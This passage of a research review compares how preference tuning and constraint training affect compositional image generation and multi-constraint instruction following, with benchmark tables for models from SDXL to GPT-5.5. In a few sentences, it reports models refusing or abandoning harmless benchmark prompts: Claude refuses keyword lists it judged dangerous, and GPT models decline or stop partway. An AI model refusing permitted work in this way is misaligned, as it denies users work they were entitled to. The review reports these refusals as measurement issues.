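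The averages hide a large difference between skills. Diffusion-DPO raised SDXL's T2I-CompBench scores by 9.0 points for colour, 8.5 for texture and 5.0 for shape, but only 2.9 for counts and 0.8 for positions. On GenEval's position prompts, SDXL's score fell from 12.8% to 10.8% with Diffusion-DPO, and even ToPO reached only 16.8%. Flow-GRPO raised a newer model's position score from 16% to 94%, so image models can learn this skill after pretraining, but they don't seem to learn it from Pick-a-Pic's pairs.

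A gain of 0.4 in PickScore and a gain of 1.4 points on GenEval have no common unit, so it is easier to compare how the models rank on each measure. On SDXL, preference scores are a poor guide to composition. MaPO beat the untuned model on all five preference and image-text scores but not on GenEval. InPO beat Diffusion-DPO on HPSv2 and ImageReward but trailed it on both compositional tests. Diffusion-DPO and ToPO had almost the same PickScore, yet ToPO scored 2.5 points higher on GenEval.

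On Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, the models rank in the same order on all five measures in the table. ToPO improves composition substantially, gaining 7.1 points on GenEval and 7.3 on T2I-CompBench. Most of that gain comes from fine-tuning on the preferred images alone, which produced the model ToPO started from. The same fine-tuning made SDXL worse. A likely reason is that the preferred images in Pick-a-Pic are generally better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's own images, in both composition and looks, but not better than SDXL's.

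Fu and colleagues tested an even stronger model, Ovis-U1, which generates and edits images. It scored 89% on GenEval before tuning, so it had little room to improve on that test.

| Ovis-U1 | HPSv2 | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.299 | 89 | 83.7 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.300 | 88 | 83.8 |
| Diffusion-DPO with SDPO | 0.308 | 89 | 84.8 |

Ordinary Diffusion-DPO barely improved composition or HPSv2 here. SDPO raised HPSv2 and produced a small gain of 1.1 points on DPG-Bench, but it did not improve GenEval. DPG-Bench's prompts are several times as long as GenEval's.

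In Xu and colleagues' blind study of SDXL, 16 participants compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred ToPO's images to the untuned model's 73% of the time for visual appeal and 67% for faithfulness to the prompt. This is good evidence that people notice better compliance on ordinary prompts. But the participants gave one verdict on faithfulness for each image, so the study can't show which constraints the tuned model followed better.

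### Tuning on simple prompts, testing on complex ones

Ren and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether gains from preference tuning carry over to harder prompts. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 45 simple prompts about animals, then tested it on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts. Their method, TailorPO, produces two candidates from the same half-denoised image, uses a reward model to estimate which will turn out better, and applies DPO to that step. A variant, TailorPO-G, also adjusts the better candidate towards a higher reward.

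The table compares the gain over the untuned model on the animal prompts with the gain on the complex prompts. Each row shows a model tuned on the score named in that row.

| Reward and score | TailorPO, animals | TailorPO, complex | TailorPO-G, animals | TailorPO-G, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | +0.87 | +0.57 | +1.17 | +0.76 |
| ImageReward | +0.55 | +0.15 | +0.61 | +0.29 |
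| HPSv2 | +0.86 | +0.85 | +0.52 | +0.46 |
| PickScore | +0.14 | +0.11 | +0.48 | +0.19 |
| Compressibility | +98.8 | +91.6 | – | – |

Every score rose on the complex prompts, which were not in the model's training data. Almost all of the HPSv2 gain and about two thirds of the aesthetic gain carried over. Ren and colleagues conclude that the model did not merely overfit to simple prompts, and they are right about the qualities these scores measure.

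However, the results are weak evidence of compliance. The compressibility reward favors images with smaller JPEG files. Its gain carried over almost completely to the complex prompts, where the score rose from −99 to −7, but a smaller file doesn't show that an image contains what the prompt asked for. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt either. The other three rewards take the prompt into account, but none of them checks constraints one by one. With ImageReward, only a quarter to a half of the gain carried over.

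Tuning an image model on one reward model can also lower its scores on others. When Ren and colleagues tuned on HPSv2 and tested on the animal prompts, ImageReward rose from 0.65 to 0.92, but the aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.45 and PickScore from 20.20 to 20.04. Tuning on any of the other three reward models raised all four scores.

### Making pairs by damaging the prompt

If Pick-a-Pic's pairs mix beauty with faithfulness, one solution is to build pairs that differ mainly in faithfulness. Kim and colleagues deleted 40% to 70% of the tokens from each of 200,000 prompts. They treat the output from the full prompt as preferred and the output from the damaged prompt as rejected, so no one has to label the pairs. Diffusion-DPO trains on the noise that was added to two finished images, while their method, DDSPO, trains on the starting model's own predictions at each step under the full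 and damaged prompts.

DDSPO raised GenEval scores on every model they tried:

| Model | GenEval, untuned | GenEval, DDSPO | Counting, untuned | Counting, DDSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 42.5 | 50.5 | 32 | 44 |
| SDXL | 52.3 | 60.5 | 37 | 41 |
| SANA | 68.1 | 72.7 | 68 | 69 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 71.2 | 73.8 | 66 | 52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 71.7 | 74.4 | 72 | 73 |

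The training pairs seem to matter more than the algorithm. Diffusion-DPO, trained on the same pairs as DDSPO, raised Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 42.5 to 48.4, about three quarters of DDSPO's gain. With Pick-a-Pic pairs, it raised the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5 by only 2.1 points. But the two studies used different settings, which can change scores a lot. Untuned SDXL scores 57.8 in Xu and colleagues' tests and 52.3 in Kim and colleagues', a bigger difference than most methods' gains.

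Kim and colleagues also built preference pairs for beauty. A language model rewrote each prompt to make the resulting image less attractive, and the image from the rewritten prompt was used as the rejected output. The two aims can therefore be compared on the same model, SDXL, with the same training method.

| Pairs built for | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 52.3 | 40.3 | 27.89 | 22.27 |
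| Faithfulness | 60.5 | 48.6 | 28.64 | 22.66 |
| Beauty | 58.1 | 47.0 | 28.78 | 22.70 |
| Half of each | 60.1 | 48.6 | 28.79 | 22.69 |

Training for beauty raised GenEval scores about 70% as much as training for faithfulness did, and T2I-CompBench scores about 80% as much. This is strong evidence that tuning for looks also affects composition. This may be partly because both kinds of training pair teach the model to stay closer to a full prompt than to a damaged one. The rewriting meant to remove beauty may also have removed some content.

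In the table, the faithfulness and beauty models differ by 0.14 on HPSv2 and 0.04 on PickScore. A reader who saw only these preference scores could not tell which model was better at following prompts.

Preference scores and composition can also move in opposite directions. SPO, a method that ranks half-denoised images with a reward model for visual quality, had the highest HPSv2 and PickScore results of the SDXL models that Kim and colleagues compared. When they applied SPO to Stable Diffusion 1.4 to try to improve faithfulness, the model's GenEval score fell from 42.5 to 39.5. The two results come from different image models, so they don't prove that the same tuning raised preference scores and worsened composition.

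### Pairs that differ in one constraint

In *Compositional Text-to-Image Generation Via Region-aware Bimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) designed pairs of captioned images that differ in a single colour, shape, texture, count or relation. They generated images with Flux.1-dev, had AI models describe the objects in them, then edited one detail in the caption and made the same change in the image. Another model checked that each image still matched its caption. For an image of a red ball and a blue cube, the wrong captions include one with the colours swapped and others that give both objects the same colour.

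Their method, BiDPO, trains the model on both images in a pair, matching each with its own caption and not with the other image's caption. For edits to attributes and actions, the part of the image that changed counts twice as much as the rest. This extra weight addresses the problem with the robot's number, because the model no longer has to infer which part of the image decided the comparison.

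The table shows SDXL's GenEval scores before training, after ordinary Diffusion-DPO on these pairs, and after BiDPO.

| GenEval category | Untuned | Diffusion-DPO | BiDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95 | 99 | 100 |
| Two objects | 68 | 78 | 87 |
| Counting | 42 | 15 | 56 |
| Colours | 85 | 89 | 90 |
| Position | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Two colours | 19 | 23 | 23 |
| Overall | 53 | 53 | 62 |

With Diffusion-DPO, the overall score stayed at 53 only because a sharp drop in counting offset gains in every other category. The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Kim and colleagues applied DDSPO to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, whose two-object score rose from 86 to 95 while its counting score fell from 66 to 52. The tuned models may be drawing extra copies of objects, which would raise the two-object score but lower the counting score, because GenEval penalises extra copies only on its counting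 prompts.

BiDPO avoided the collapse and improved other scores too. DPG-Bench rose from 73.4 to 78.8 and HPSv2 from 30.2 to 32.9. The largest gains were on T2I-CompBench, where colour rose from 58.9 to 79.4, but this benchmark may not be fully independent of the training data. Liu and colleagues list its test set as a source of training captions in their main text, but its training set in their appendix. As with the Pick-a-Pic models, position improved little, from 21.2 to 23.4.

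### Did the gains reach GenEval 2?

Liu and colleagues also tested BiDPO on GenEval 2, which offers the best view of how preference tuning affects prompts with many constraints. Their results for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium look remarkable:

| Atomicity | Untuned | BiDPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52.0 | 52.2 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 40.8 | +10.8 |
| 5 | 16.0 | 18.3 | +2.3 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 27.6 | +19.6 |
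| 7 | 0.0 | 14.2 | +14.2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 9.3 | +5.3 |
| 9 | 2.0 | 7.0 | +5.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 3.3 | +3.3 |

BiDPO gained nothing on prompts with three atoms but 14 to 20 points on those with six and seven, so its gain appeared on the harder prompts. However, the tuned and untuned scores probably come from different judges. The untuned scores are all even percentages, as in Kamath and colleagues' human study, which had 50 prompts at each atomicity. The Flux scores that Liu and colleagues list average 15.3%, which equals the human score from that study. BiDPO's scores, such as 52.2 and 9.3, could not come from single verdicts on 50 images and look like the automatic geometric mean. That measure tends to be higher than human scores, so some or all of the apparent gain could come from the change of judge.

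The results for SDXL are easier to trust because they use the automatic score both before and after training. The geometric mean rose from 9.1 to 10.9, compared with a nine-point gain on GenEval. The arithmetic mean, which estimates per-constraint accuracy, rose from 50.1 to 56.7. If constraints fail independently, this would raise all-correct accuracy only from about 3% to 5% on prompts of this length, so a large rise in the geometric mean was unlikely.

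GenEval prompts average 2.33 atoms, so by the same arithmetic, a rise from 53% to 62% implies that per-atom accuracy went from about 76% to 81%. BiDPO gained about five points per atom on GenEval and 6.6 on GenEval 2. It eliminated 22% of the per-atom failures on GenEval and 13% on GenEval 2. The two benchmarks use different judges, so these figures are rough, but most of the improvement seems to have carried over to longer prompts and less familiar objects. The improvement is hard to see in the all-correct score because SDXL still gets more than four in ten atoms wrong.

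## Language models given one to hundreds of constraints

In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.5 failed more than half of the prompts with seven constraints. The same model followed about 99% of 5,000 instructions in a single prompt in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026), an informal test by Arize, which sells evaluation software. The tests differ in what each constraint requires, whether one miss fails the whole output, and how much the model can write.

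### One to twelve constraints

Vasileva's test, Constraint Saturation Evaluation, has more than 4,000 prompts, each with 1 to 12 constraints drawn from 36 types. A program checks every constraint. The types range from simple ones, such as including a given word, to ones that are awkward even for a person, such as writing sentences whose word counts form a palindrome.

The renewable energy essay prompt described earlier is one of the four-constraint prompts. The table shows how often the outputs of 15 models met each type of constraint in that prompt, first when the constraint appeared alone and then on average across prompts of every size.

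| Constraint in the essay prompt | Met when alone | Met on average |
|---|---|---|
| Include "solar", "carbon" and "wind" | 98% | 80% |
| Exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences | 100% | 40% |
| No word longer than eight characters | 82% | 47% |
| No letter "e" | 47% | 51% |

The figures in the last row are for forbidden letters in general. The set normally forbids letters less common than "e", so this example is harder than most.

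Vasileva found that constraints on structure lose reliability about twice as fast as constraints on particular words and letters. A model can include a required word at any point, but it has to keep track of paragraphs until the end. Many failures are near misses. When every word in the text had to be different, outputs scored 79% on a measure that gives partial credit, but only 28% passed.

Averaged over all models and types, per-constraint accuracy at k constraints closely follows

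72.0% × 0.922^(k−1).

Each extra constraint therefore lowers the average pass rate by about 8% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with one to eight constraints, and it predicted the averages for nine to twelve with a mean error of 0.2 points. The formula gives an average pass rate of 41% at eight constraints, where models completed only 5.7% of the prompts.

The averages hide large differences between models. The table gives five models' per-constraint accuracy and the number of constraints at which each model's all-correct accuracy first drops below 50%.

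| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | All-correct below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 91% | 80% | 53% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 79% | 84% | 66% | 37% | 6 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80% | 73% | 50% | 24% | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78% | 65% | 54% | 42% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62% | 52% | 43% | 37% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models drop below 50% at three constraints or fewer. Models can also rank differently on short prompts than on long ones. Claude 4.6 Opus beats Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite by nine points at four constraints but trails it by 19 at twelve.

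### Do constraints fail together?

The p^k formula assumes that constraints fail independently. To test this, Vasileva calculated the correlation between the pass/fail results of each pair of constraints. A correlation of 1 means the two always fail in the same outputs, and 0 means their failures are unrelated. She did this separately for each model and adjusted for the number of constraints, because otherwise weak models and long prompts would make all failures look related.

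The mean correlation over 601 pairs was 0.067, so failures are close to independent, and assuming independence slightly underestimates success. If a model meets each of two constraints 80% of the time, it would meet both 64% of the time if failures were independent and 65% of the time with this correlation. With eight constraints, the same correlation between all pairs would raise the chance of meeting all eight from 17% to 24%, according to a standard model of correlated outcomes (the beta-binomial).

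The few strong correlations occur when two constraints test the same property. If one constraint asks for five sentences whose first letters spell "DREAM" and another also asks for five sentences, an output with six fails both. The correlation between these two types is 0.50. Only one pair had a correlation below −0.05, so Vasileva concludes that only better accuracy on each constraint, not a different choice of constraints, can avoid the collapse.

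Adding constraints made each one harder to satisfy without making them fail in the same outputs. GPT-5.5's per-constraint accuracy fell from 98.4% with one constraint to 83.8% with seven. If failures are independent, the chance of satisfying all seven constraints is the per-constraint accuracy raised to the seventh power. That would be about 89% if accuracy had stayed at 98.4%, but it is 29% at 83.8%. The measured score was below 50%. Most of the predicted drop therefore comes from the lower per-constraint accuracy, whose effect is compounded across seven constraints.

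### The same tasks with more instructions

*When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) reached the same result with easier constraints and older models. Its test set, ManyIFEval, takes 216 writing tasks from IFEval and gives each one 1 to 10 compatible instructions, drawn from 15 types such as a required number of bullet points or a forbidden keyword. The task stays the same while the number of instructions changes, and programs check the responses.

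The last two columns of the table show p^k for ten instructions, first using the accuracy measured on single instructions and then the accuracy measured on ten.

| Model | Per-constraint, 1 instruction | Per-constraint, 10 | All-correct, 10 | Predicted from 1 | Predicted from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 100% | 98% | 78% | 100% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
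| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 54% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 19% | 66% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 60% | 6% |

Harada and colleagues ran a more careful version of this comparison on six models, predicting the success rate for each prompt by multiplying the rates for its specific instructions. For ten instructions, the predictions were off by 34 points on average when they used rates measured on single instructions, and by 2 points when they used rates measured with nine other instructions present.

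The last three models in the table, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, score similarly on the easy prompts in IFEval (86.1, 84.3 and 84.1), but with ten instructions Qwen completes 2% of the prompts and the other two about 20%. Scores on medium-length prompts partly predict these results. A simple regression fitted to prompts with up to five instructions predicted the ten-instruction scores with an average error of 15 points, and fitting it to prompts with up to nine reduced the error to 3.

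An AI judge would have hidden much of the decline. With GPT-4o as the judge, all-correct accuracy fell from 82% at five instructions to 66% at ten, while the checking programs showed a fall from 57% to 21%.

### When the average stays high

Harada and colleagues also tested Python programming with one to six style rules. GPT-4o's per-constraint accuracy barely changed, from 93% to 94%, while its all-correct accuracy fell from 93% to 68%. Multiplying the per-constraint accuracies accounts for this drop, since 0.94^6 is 69%. In MathIF, a 2025 set of maths problems with added constraints, per-constraint accuracy also stays flat or rises while all-correct accuracy falls.

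Given six rules per prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 80% of the rules but followed all six in only 1% of prompts. If it had an independent 80% chance of following each rule, it would have followed all six in 26% of prompts (0.80^6). Most of the failures came from one rule, which limited lines to 79 characters. Claude followed this rule 97% of the time when it was the only one, but 2% of the time alongside the other five.

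A likely reason is that another rule requires the MIT License notice, whose sentences run far past 79 characters unless the model breaks them up. The model can follow both rules, but including the notice makes it harder to stay within 79 characters.

Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, put more weight on such tension between instructions. They tested prompts with up to ten instructions and found that growing conflict is an important reason performance declines. This doesn't necessarily contradict Vasileva, who, like Harada and colleagues, removed combinations known to be incompatible before testing. A developer who keeps adding rules to a prompt doesn't screen them this way, so conflict may matter more in practice than in those two test sets.

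### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva tested three ways of helping models without retraining them, each on three models.

The first method, having the model write a plan before answering, made no consistent difference compared with a control that had the same output allowance, and GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with planning. The size of the allowance mattered more. With a larger allowance and no planning, DeepSeek V4 Pro first dropped below 50% at five constraints instead of three.

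The second was to show the model its own answer and ask for a corrected version. All-correct accuracy rose by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus.

The third was to generate five answers and count the prompt as passed if any of them met every constraint. If a model completes 30% of prompts and each attempt is independent, five attempts should complete 83%, because the chance that all five fail is 0.7^5, or 17%. If attempts were independent, the peak gains for the three models in this test would have been 51 to 54 points, but the measured peaks were 22 to 24. The models wrote different answers each time but kept failing the same prompts. Correction and retries each moved the 50% point only one or two constraints higher.

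Built-in reasoning helped more in ManyIFEval than planning did in Vasileva's test. Harada and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 completed 38% of ten-instruction prompts, twice as many as DeepSeek-V3, and that o3-mini went from 53% at low reasoning effort to 78% at high effort. DeepSeek-R1 goes through the instructions one by one as it reasons. Planning may have added little in Vasileva's test because some of her models already reason this way when they have enough room.

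### How far to trust the limit of seven

Vasileva's limit of seven applies to a particular mix of constraints, many of which are hard even on their own. On one-constraint prompts, the 15 models averaged 71%, and only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro exceeded 90%. o3-mini is older than GPT-5.5 but can complete 78% of ManyIFEval's ten-instruction prompts because the instructions are easier.

The longest prompts are also an unusual selection, because the program that assembles them rejects about 98% of random twelve-constraint combinations as incompatible, compared with 32% at four constraints. About 24 million twelve-constraint combinations remain. Vasileva found no significant change in the average difficulty of their constraints, but she measured the difficulty of each constraint alone. Twelve compatible constraints can still leave very few acceptable texts when combined, which may explain some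 of the decline.

Some failures have little to do with the constraints. Models had to put their final answer between two markers, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 47% of its outputs, Kimi K2.6 in 67% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73%. Without the markers, the checking programs score the entire output, including any visible reasoning, and the output often fails every constraint. Most models had an output limit of 4,096 tokens, but Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384, and the higher limit alone moved it from tenth place to second. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro also refused to answer about half of the prompts that they failed but that were possible to satisfy.

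The checkers reject some correct answers and pass some outputs that should fail. In a spot check of near misses on an ordering puzzle, about 27% had the right order in a format the program couldn't read. Of the outputs that passed a requirement for code blocks, 82% contained empty blocks.

These problems make the rankings of the affected models unreliable, but they matter less for GPT-5.5, whose decline is clear. The test doesn't cover models newer than GPT-5.5 and its contemporaries, so the limit of seven applies to early 2026.

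### From ten rules to five thousand

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models for a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest named words to include or avoid. The table shows all-correct accuracy.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
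|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% | 0% |

If failures are independent, a model that follows each rule 95% of the time would follow all 80 rules in fewer than 2% of prompts, so a model can score zero at 80 rules while following most of them. Under the same assumption, Sonnet 5's results imply that it followed 99.4% of the rules when there were ten and 96.5% when there were 40.

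Eliav also fitted curves to the share of individual rules followed. For Claude Haiku, that share starts to drop steeply at around 100 rules, although the model follows every rule in only 12% of prompts with 40 rules. The same outputs could therefore support a limit of fewer than 40 rules or of about 100, depending on the measure.

Results for lists of different lengths are harder to compare because the mix of rules also changes. The five fixed rules make up half of a ten-rule list but only 3% of a 160-rule list, so the average rule probably gets easier as the list gets longer.

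Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, avoids this problem by using only one kind of rule, which replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. A program can check the word at every position, so each replacement is a separate pass/fail trial. From more than 640,000 trials with GPT-4o mini, Kutomanov estimates that the model can be given 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, the number fell to 18 or 19. The limit therefore depends on how often the rules apply, even for one model and one kind of rule. It also depends on the 95% standard, since at that accuracy a text that used each of 37 rules once would be fully correct only about 15% of the time.

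The longest lists of constraints come from IFScale, which asks for a business report containing up to 500 specified keywords. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models and measured the share of keywords each included. The best model included 68% of the keywords when given 500. Strong reasoning models were nearly perfect up to some number of keywords and then declined, while others lost accuracy steadily or dropped early.

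Those results were soon out of date. When Arize repeated the test in May 2026, three of the original models still gave similar curves, but newer models included all 500 keywords. Arize then extended the list to as many as 10,000 words. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750, and Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

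At these lengths, models also failed for reasons other than losing track of words. Claude refused some lists because certain combinations of words looked dangerous, even after Arize had removed the most suspicious ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on reasoning. GPT-5.5 occasionally stopped partway and wrote that the report was impractical. Arize ran few trials (92 calls to GPT-5.5 in total), so the exact limits are rough, but the improvement over 2025 is far too large to be noise.

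### Why the limits range from seven to thousands

| Test | Constraints | Score | Example result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasileva | 36 types, many on counts and order | All-correct | GPT-5.5: below 50% at 7 |
| Harada and colleagues | 15 types from IFEval | All-correct | o3-mini (high effort): 78% at 10 |
| Eliav | Mostly words to include or avoid | All-correct | Sonnet 5: 24% at 40 |
| Kutomanov | Word replacements | Per-constraint | GPT-4o mini: 95% at 37 or 38 |
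| Jaroslawicz and colleagues | Keywords to include | Per-constraint | Best 2025 model: 68% at 500 |
| Arize | Keywords to include | Per-constraint | GPT-5.5: about 99% at 5,000 |

The scoring rule explains part of the range. An output that includes 99% of 5,000 keywords leaves out about 50, so it would fail under all-correct scoring. But the scoring rule can't explain most of the gap between seven and 5,000, because Arize reports perfect scores at 500 keywords, and a perfect output passes under either rule.

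The type of constraint probably matters most. A model can add a missing keyword without affecting the other keywords, but when a prompt combines an exact word count, a palindrome of sentence lengths and a ban on repeated words, adding a word to satisfy one constraint can break the others.

Which constraints are hardest also varies by model. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided forbidden keywords 99.9% of the time but hit a target range for reading ease only 54% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B scored 81% on both. Whether a measured limit favoured Gemini or Llama would therefore depend on which of these constraints the test used.

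Output length matters too. Arize's business report can grow with the list of keywords, but Eliav's essay has to fit all its required words within a word-count range. Vasileva's exact word counts, from 40 to 60, are tighter still. The length limit may help explain why Eliav's models almost never followed every rule in an 80-rule prompt while other recent models included 500 keywords without missing any, although Eliav's prompts also had forbidden words and five rules on structure. However, a rule that applies to each sentence can fail more often in a longer text.

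### The order of the constraints

When given long lists of instructions, models tend to follow the earlier ones more often. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found this bias in IFScale, and Kutomanov describes how it changes with the number of keywords. With few keywords, models miss early and late ones about equally often. The bias towards early keywords peaks at around 150 to 200 keywords, then fades at the highest numbers, when models miss words throughout the list.

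Vasileva shuffled the constraints in each prompt and found almost no effect of position. The average correlation between a constraint's position and its pass rate was 0.029 in absolute value, and its sign varied with the number of constraints. This is consistent with the IFScale result, since her prompts contain at most twelve constraints.

Shuffling constraints tests whether models follow a constraint better near the start or the end, but it can miss the effect of a well-chosen order. In a 2025 study that Vasileva and Kutomanov both discuss, Zeng and colleagues found that models did best when the hardest constraints came first, and that order could change performance by up to 25%.

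Where the whole list appears in the conversation can also matter. Eliav put the same rules either in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, or in the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance rate by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, but made no clear difference for Sonnet 5. A test that uses only one placement can therefore favour some models over others.

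## IFEval, IFBench and chat scores across the stages of post-training

The tests in the previous section changed the number of constraints in a prompt. IFEval and IFBench differ mainly in the kind of constraint, because most prompts in both have only one or two. The language model Tulu 3 8B was scored on both after each stage of its post-training, and also received a chat score that depends on preference judgments. Preference tuning raised all three scores. Further training on checkable rewards raised the IFEval and IFBench scores much further but lowered the chat score by over a third.

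### Ordinary constraints and strange ones

The constraints in IFEval's 541 prompts are mostly ordinary. Typical ones set a minimum word count, an exact number of bullet points or a fixed closing phrase. Others ban commas or require the whole answer in lowercase.

For most of IFBench's 300 prompts, Pyatkin and colleagues took a real request from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and added a constraint. Annotators checked that the request and the constraint fitted together. Some constraints are ordinary, such as starting the answer with a verb. Many are strange:

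- Each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet.
- Every word must have a prime number of letters.
- The last word of each sentence must be the first word of the next.
- The answer must include at least ten palindromes of five or more letters.

Short programs check the constraints in both sets, and the main score is all-correct accuracy. Strict scoring checks the output unchanged. Loose scoring also accepts outputs that pass after the program removes the first or last line or some of the formatting, which helps a model that opens with "Sure, here is your answer".

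The number of constraints per prompt can't explain why IFBench scores are lower than IFEval scores. After preference tuning, Tulu 3 8B scored 81.1% on IFEval. IFEval prompts have one, two or three constraints each, so if constraints fail independently, the model met about 87% of them. At the same rate it would pass about 85% of IFBench prompts, which have fewer constraints each, but it passed only 25.5%.

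### The gain from DPO depends on the scale

Tulu 3's developers trained it first to imitate example answers (supervised tuning), then with DPO, and finally with checkable rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues list its scores after each stage.

| Tulu 3 8B after | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning | 12.4 | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Checkable rewards (released model) | 34.5 | 82.4 | 28.9 |

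AlpacaEval 2 is the chat score. As *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, a judge model compares the tested model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, and the recommended version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

DPO nearly tripled the chat score. It also raised both constraint scores, but which of the two rose more depends on how the gains are compared.

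| Gain from DPO | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Rise relative to the starting score | 11% | 23% |
| Share of failures removed | 31% | 6% |
| Rise in the odds of passing | 60% | 31% |

The IFEval score rose by more points, but the IFBench score rose twice as much relative to its starting value. The share of failures removed was five times as large on IFEval. The odds of passing (passes per failure) rose from 2.7 to 4.3 on IFEval and from 0.26 to 0.34 on IFBench. Odds treat the top and bottom of the scale alike, so they are a reasonable compromise when one score starts at 73% and the other at 21%. By that measure, the gain on IFBench was clearly smaller but not negligible.

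Failures are probably the most natural measure for a user. A user whose requests resemble IFEval would see almost a third fewer failures. If the requests were more like IFBench, the model would succeed on about one more in every 20 but still fail three times out of four.

The IFBench gain of 4.8 points, or about 14 more prompts passed out of 300, is also uncertain. If the two models' results were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points, so the gain could be due to chance. The real margin is probably smaller because both models answered the same prompts. The IFEval gain of 8.3 points is well outside its margin of about 5 points.

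### Training on checkable rewards

Pyatkin and colleagues took the model from the DPO stage and trained it much more heavily on constraints than Tulu 3's developers had. They used GRPO, the method that Flow-GRPO adapts to images, generating 16 answers to each prompt and checking them with programs. The training prompts combined IFEval's 25 constraint types with 29 new ones they wrote, called IFTrain.

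| Tulu 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 33.5 | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| After further training on constraints | 21.3 | 92.2 | 44.6 |

Scores rose by 19.1 points on IFBench and 11.1 on IFEval, but IFEval lost a larger share of its failures, 59% compared with 26% on IFBench. The odds of passing rose to 2.4 times their previous value on IFBench and 2.8 times on IFEval. At least when measured by odds, most of the improvement therefore carried over to the new constraint types.

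The breakdown by category shows where the IFBench gain came from.

| Category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval: upper and lower case | 82.9 | 92.0 |
| IFEval: format | 94.2 | 99.2 |
| IFEval: keywords | 79.3 | 95.4 |
| IFEval: length | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench: counting | 45.3 | 53.1 |
| IFBench: format | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| IFBench: words | 7.0 | 48.1 |
| IFBench: sentences | 13.3 | 36.7 |

The score on the "words" category, which includes the alphabet and prime-number constraints, rose from almost zero to nearly half. This suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model could follow these constraints and mostly needed training on similar ones.

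Some of the training constraints were closer to the test than the word "unseen" suggests. The published lists of IFTrain and IFBench types share one template, which requires a given keyword as a particular word of a particular sentence. Several others are similar. For example, IFTrain has a constraint to include a palindrome and another to copy the text between two character positions, while the IFBench versions require ten palindromes and use word positions. One shared template out of 58 can hardly affect the score, but because of the similar constraints, the 19-point gain measures transfer to neighbouring constraints as well as to truly new ones.

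Pyatkin and colleagues also varied the number of constraints in each training prompt. Training on up to five or six worked better than training on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Training on harder prompts therefore improved results on easier ones. The GenEval experiments went in the other direction, and training on short prompts did little for long ones.

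### Chat scores are a poor guide to compliance

In Tulu 3's DPO stage, the AlpacaEval chat score and the constraint scores rose together. During training on constraints, the chat score fell by 12 points while IFEval rose by 11. A reader who saw only AlpacaEval would conclude that DPO was a great success and the constraint training a failure.

DPO and AlpacaEval also both depend on which of two answers a judge prefers. This gives models trained with DPO an advantage on AlpacaEval, similar to the one that models trained with GenEval's detector have on GenEval.

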